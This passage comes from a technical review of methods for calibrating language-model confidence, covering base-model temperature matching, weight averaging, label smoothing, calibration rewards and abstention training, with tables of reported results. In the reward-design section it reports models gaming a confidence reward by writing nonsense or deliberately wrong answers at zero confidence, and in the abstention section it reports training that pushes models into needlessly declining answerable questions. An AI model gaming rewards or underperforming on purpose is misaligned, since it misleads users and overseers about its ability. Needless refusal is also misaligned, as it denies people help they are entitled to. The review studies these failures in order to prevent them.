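| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Two of the four models were worse calibrated with the wrong constant than with no correction. A single constant can correct only one amount of overconfidence, but a chatbot's overconfidence varies widely from question to question.

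### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Answer keys are expensive in fields such as medicine, but questions without them are plentiful. The base model's probabilities are also usually much better calibrated than the post-trained model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore run both models on the same questions and choose the temperature τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's (*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, 2025).

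Fitting the post-trained model's temperature to match the base model's confidence on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes prefer different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives only 30% to the one that the post-trained model prefers. No temperature can push a preferred option below 50%, so the best fit on that question is an infinite temperature. The base model's 30% is also a poor guide to the post-trained model's accuracy, which post-training may have improved. Luo and colleagues drop the questions on which the models disagree.

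On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which requires the correct answers, reached 0.097, but it had few labeled questions per subject, so the comparison favors the new method. The base model can come from a different model family. Using Gemma's base model, Luo and colleagues cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

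They also report that answers above any given confidence threshold became more accurate. A higher τ lowers every confidence, so fewer answers pass the threshold, and those that do are the ones the model was already surest of. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

To apply the method to a new kind of question, a developer needs a fresh batch of those questions but not their answers. The method then depends on the base model being well calibrated on those questions. Good calibration is doubtful for popular misconceptions, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-32B on TruthfulQA still fell from 0.310 to 0.052. Confidence was measured as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

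### Averaging the weights from before and after

Anyone who has both sets of weights can mix them without further training:

w = (1 − λ) · w_base + λ · w_tuned

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) mostly used a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, with nearly the same results. The table gives the paper's figures for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests instruction-following. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and a higher score means a safer model.

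| λ | MMLU-Pro, right | MMLU-Pro, ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model answers more exam questions correctly than either of the models it combines, and its calibration error (ECE) is half the tuned model's. But it loses much of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. At λ = 0.9, the model keeps nearly all of that ability, but ECE falls by only a fifth and the safety score drops by 28 points.

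In this case calibration improves as safety gets worse, because mixing moves every weight towards the base model, which had good calibration and no safety training. This doesn't show that the safety training caused the overconfidence, and temperature scaling lowers the calibration error without any loss of safety. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is public anyway. Their figures for Qwen2.5 7B don't quite support this, since the base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen and every mixture scored slightly lower, between 57.8 and 59.3.

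The method needs no answer key, and the improvement appeared on exam, science and reasoning questions. With λ at 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 29.1% to 33.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Hu and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the mixtures' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better or is just lower.

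### Softer targets during fine-tuning

Label smoothing changes the fine-tuning itself. Normally the whole target sits on the token that comes next in the example answer, and the penalty keeps falling as the model's probability for that token approaches 100%. Smoothing takes a share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

- Target for the example's token = (1 − β) + β/K
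- Target for every other token = β/K

With β at 0.1 and a large vocabulary, the penalty is lowest at a probability of about 90%, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. The correction is crude and would make a calibrated model underconfident. If a token follows in 70% of cases, for example, the smoothed penalty is lowest at 63%. Smoothing helps because instruction tuning tends to leave models too confident.

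In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on a broad mixture of instructions, with and without label smoothing, and tested them on MMLU.

| Model | ECE without → with smoothing | Accuracy without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 → 0.028 | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 → 0.012 | 65.1% → 64.6% |
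| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 → 0.020 | 53.3% → 53.1% |

The gain carried over from written instructions to multiple-choice exams. It was much smaller in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights. The proposed explanation is that combining short internal vectors with a large vocabulary limits how far a model can concentrate its probability, so there is less overconfidence to remove.

Narrower training data gave a far worse result. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models with smoothing on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed. The average calibration error was 0.646, compared with 0.085 before this training. One model had an error of 1.0, which is possible only if it gives the same answer in every sample and is always wrong, so it was broken rather than just miscalibrated. Smoothing on a broad mixture of instructions seems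 safer than smoothing on one kind of short question, though the two studies also started from different models.

Jin and colleagues propose a method that adjusts a separate temperature for each token during fine-tuning and favours spread-out probabilities as long as the model still fits its training data. On multiple-choice questions unlike the training data, the method lowered the ECE of all four models. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. On questions similar to the training data, plain temperature scaling did better for every model.

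### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions with known answers can also repair calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 500 training questions to compare this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. The figures are for Qwen3-8B and measure confidence by the probability of the final choice.

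| Training | CommonsenseQA (trained on), right | ECE | OpenBookQA (new), right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the supervised model answers at once, whereas the other model reasons first and has usually settled on an answer before it writes one. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from the untrained Qwen3 models, at least 94% of the replies gave the final choice a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces, and hardly any of those were uncertain.

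### Scoring the stated confidence

One way round this is to have the model write its confidence as a number and include the number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

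R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², so the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating p. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

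The balance between the reward for correct answers and the squared-error penalty on stated confidence matters. With the penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model on that reward, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four question sets. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6% with the doubled penalty and 20.3% with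 the normal one.

They also connect these rewards to the exams Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalize wrong answers. Averaging the score on such an exam over all confidence thresholds t, with weights of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so many couldn't be answered from the text. The other six datasets cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

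| Reward | HotpotQA, right | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets, right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both calibration and discrimination improved, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six other sets, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21 and correctness training had 0.46. A constant confidence of 0.562, the model's average accuracy, would have scored 0.246. Most of the improvement therefore comes from no longer stating near-certainty on every answer, and a smaller part from stating lower confidence on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

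Prompting for caution helped far less. The correctness-trained model still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it had to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

Training on mathematics transferred less well. On five other datasets, ECE was 0.25 after RLCR and 0.49 after correctness training, but AUROC reached only 0.60. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high on new kinds of questions, and that the model may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

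### Models that never write a low number

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the limited gains. Before this kind of training, the three models it examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies, wrong answers included. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's tendency to state a given number in proportion to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes "0.3" once in a thousand replies, rewarding a well-placed "0.3" has almost no effect. This may explain why stated confidence hardly moved in the Qwen3 run described earlier, although its reward included a Brier term.

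They address this with a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. They sample 50 solutions to each question and give each solution a target confidence halfway between the share that were right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.4, so a right solution gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. They then train the model on an equal number of examples for each target value. On wrong solutions, they train it only to write the confidence number, so it doesn't learn to copy the reasoning.

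The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Supervised round only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
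| Supervised round, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

In Wang and colleagues' test results, AUROC is clearly higher after RLCR training, although they write that it failed to increase during training. The supervised round alone improved calibration on the other questions but worsened discrimination, so it had mainly taught the model to state lower confidence. The combination did best on every measure, but its Brier score on the other questions was still 0.232, compared with 0.248 for a constant confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. RLCR alone scored 0.311, worse than the constant.

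Other variants still have the transfer problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for accuracy and training for calibration change the weights in conflicting directions, and separates the two goals in training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that method's ECE on the other questions was 0.32, about the same as RLCR's, and 0.17 after the supervised round. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

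Confidence levels expressed in words carry less information than numbers. When Wang and colleagues had the model choose between "low", "medium" and "high" instead of writing a probability, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.82 to 0.74. If a model calls both a 75% answer and a 95% answer "high", the label doesn't distinguish between them.

### Training to say "I don't know"

To train a model to express uncertainty, developers first need to find out which questions it gets wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) implements R-Tuning by having the starting model answer every training question and checking its answers. Each training example pairs the question with the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. These labels therefore depend on the model's own accuracy rather than on how hard people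 find the question.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this fixes the threshold for answering at 50%, so a model gains on average by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. AA-Omniscience's net score sets the same threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the penalty for wrong answers and trains a separate model for each level of risk.

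A hypothetical model with 100 questions to answer illustrates the possible gain. It has a 90% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, a 60% chance for each of another 30 and a 20% chance for each of the remaining 30.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Decline below 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 38 |
| Decline below 70% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 32 |

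The third policy is too cautious for this scoring rule, but it still scores better than answering everything. A model can therefore score better after training and still abstain needlessly. Calibration scores that leave out declined questions can also hide needless abstention. If the model states 90% confidence in every answer it gives, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.13 under the second policy and to 0 under the third.

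Reinforcement learning can produce this excess caution. The usual algorithm samples several replies to a question and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose six of eight replies are wrong and earn −1, while two abstain and earn 0. The average is −0.75, so training strengthens abstention, and the group contains no right answer to strengthen. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominate early training and push models into an "abstention trap". Once all eight replies abstain, they earn the same reward and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

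*TIAR* makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts at the same question. An abstention earns a full point if the other attempts all fail and loses a point if they all succeed. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

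Better rewards can't help where the model has no usable sign that it is wrong. Cheang and colleagues found, when they trained a model to decline to answer, that some errors look like knowledge inside the network. Abstention training improves discrimination only as far as such signs exist, and it gives the user no probability for the answers the model still gives.

*CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two approaches by penalizing the squared error of confidence and rewarding abstention. It reports better calibration on the questions that models answered, but some or all of that gain may come from answering fewer questions. Models trained on two of its three question sets kept a positive score on the other sets, but all three are ordinary question-answering collections, so this is a mild test of transfer.

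Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers used these methods to train the leading commercial models. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that developers don't document the reward functions of their frontier reasoning models, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the release documents they checked. A reward for abstaining could explain the Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates, but so could other kinds of post-training.
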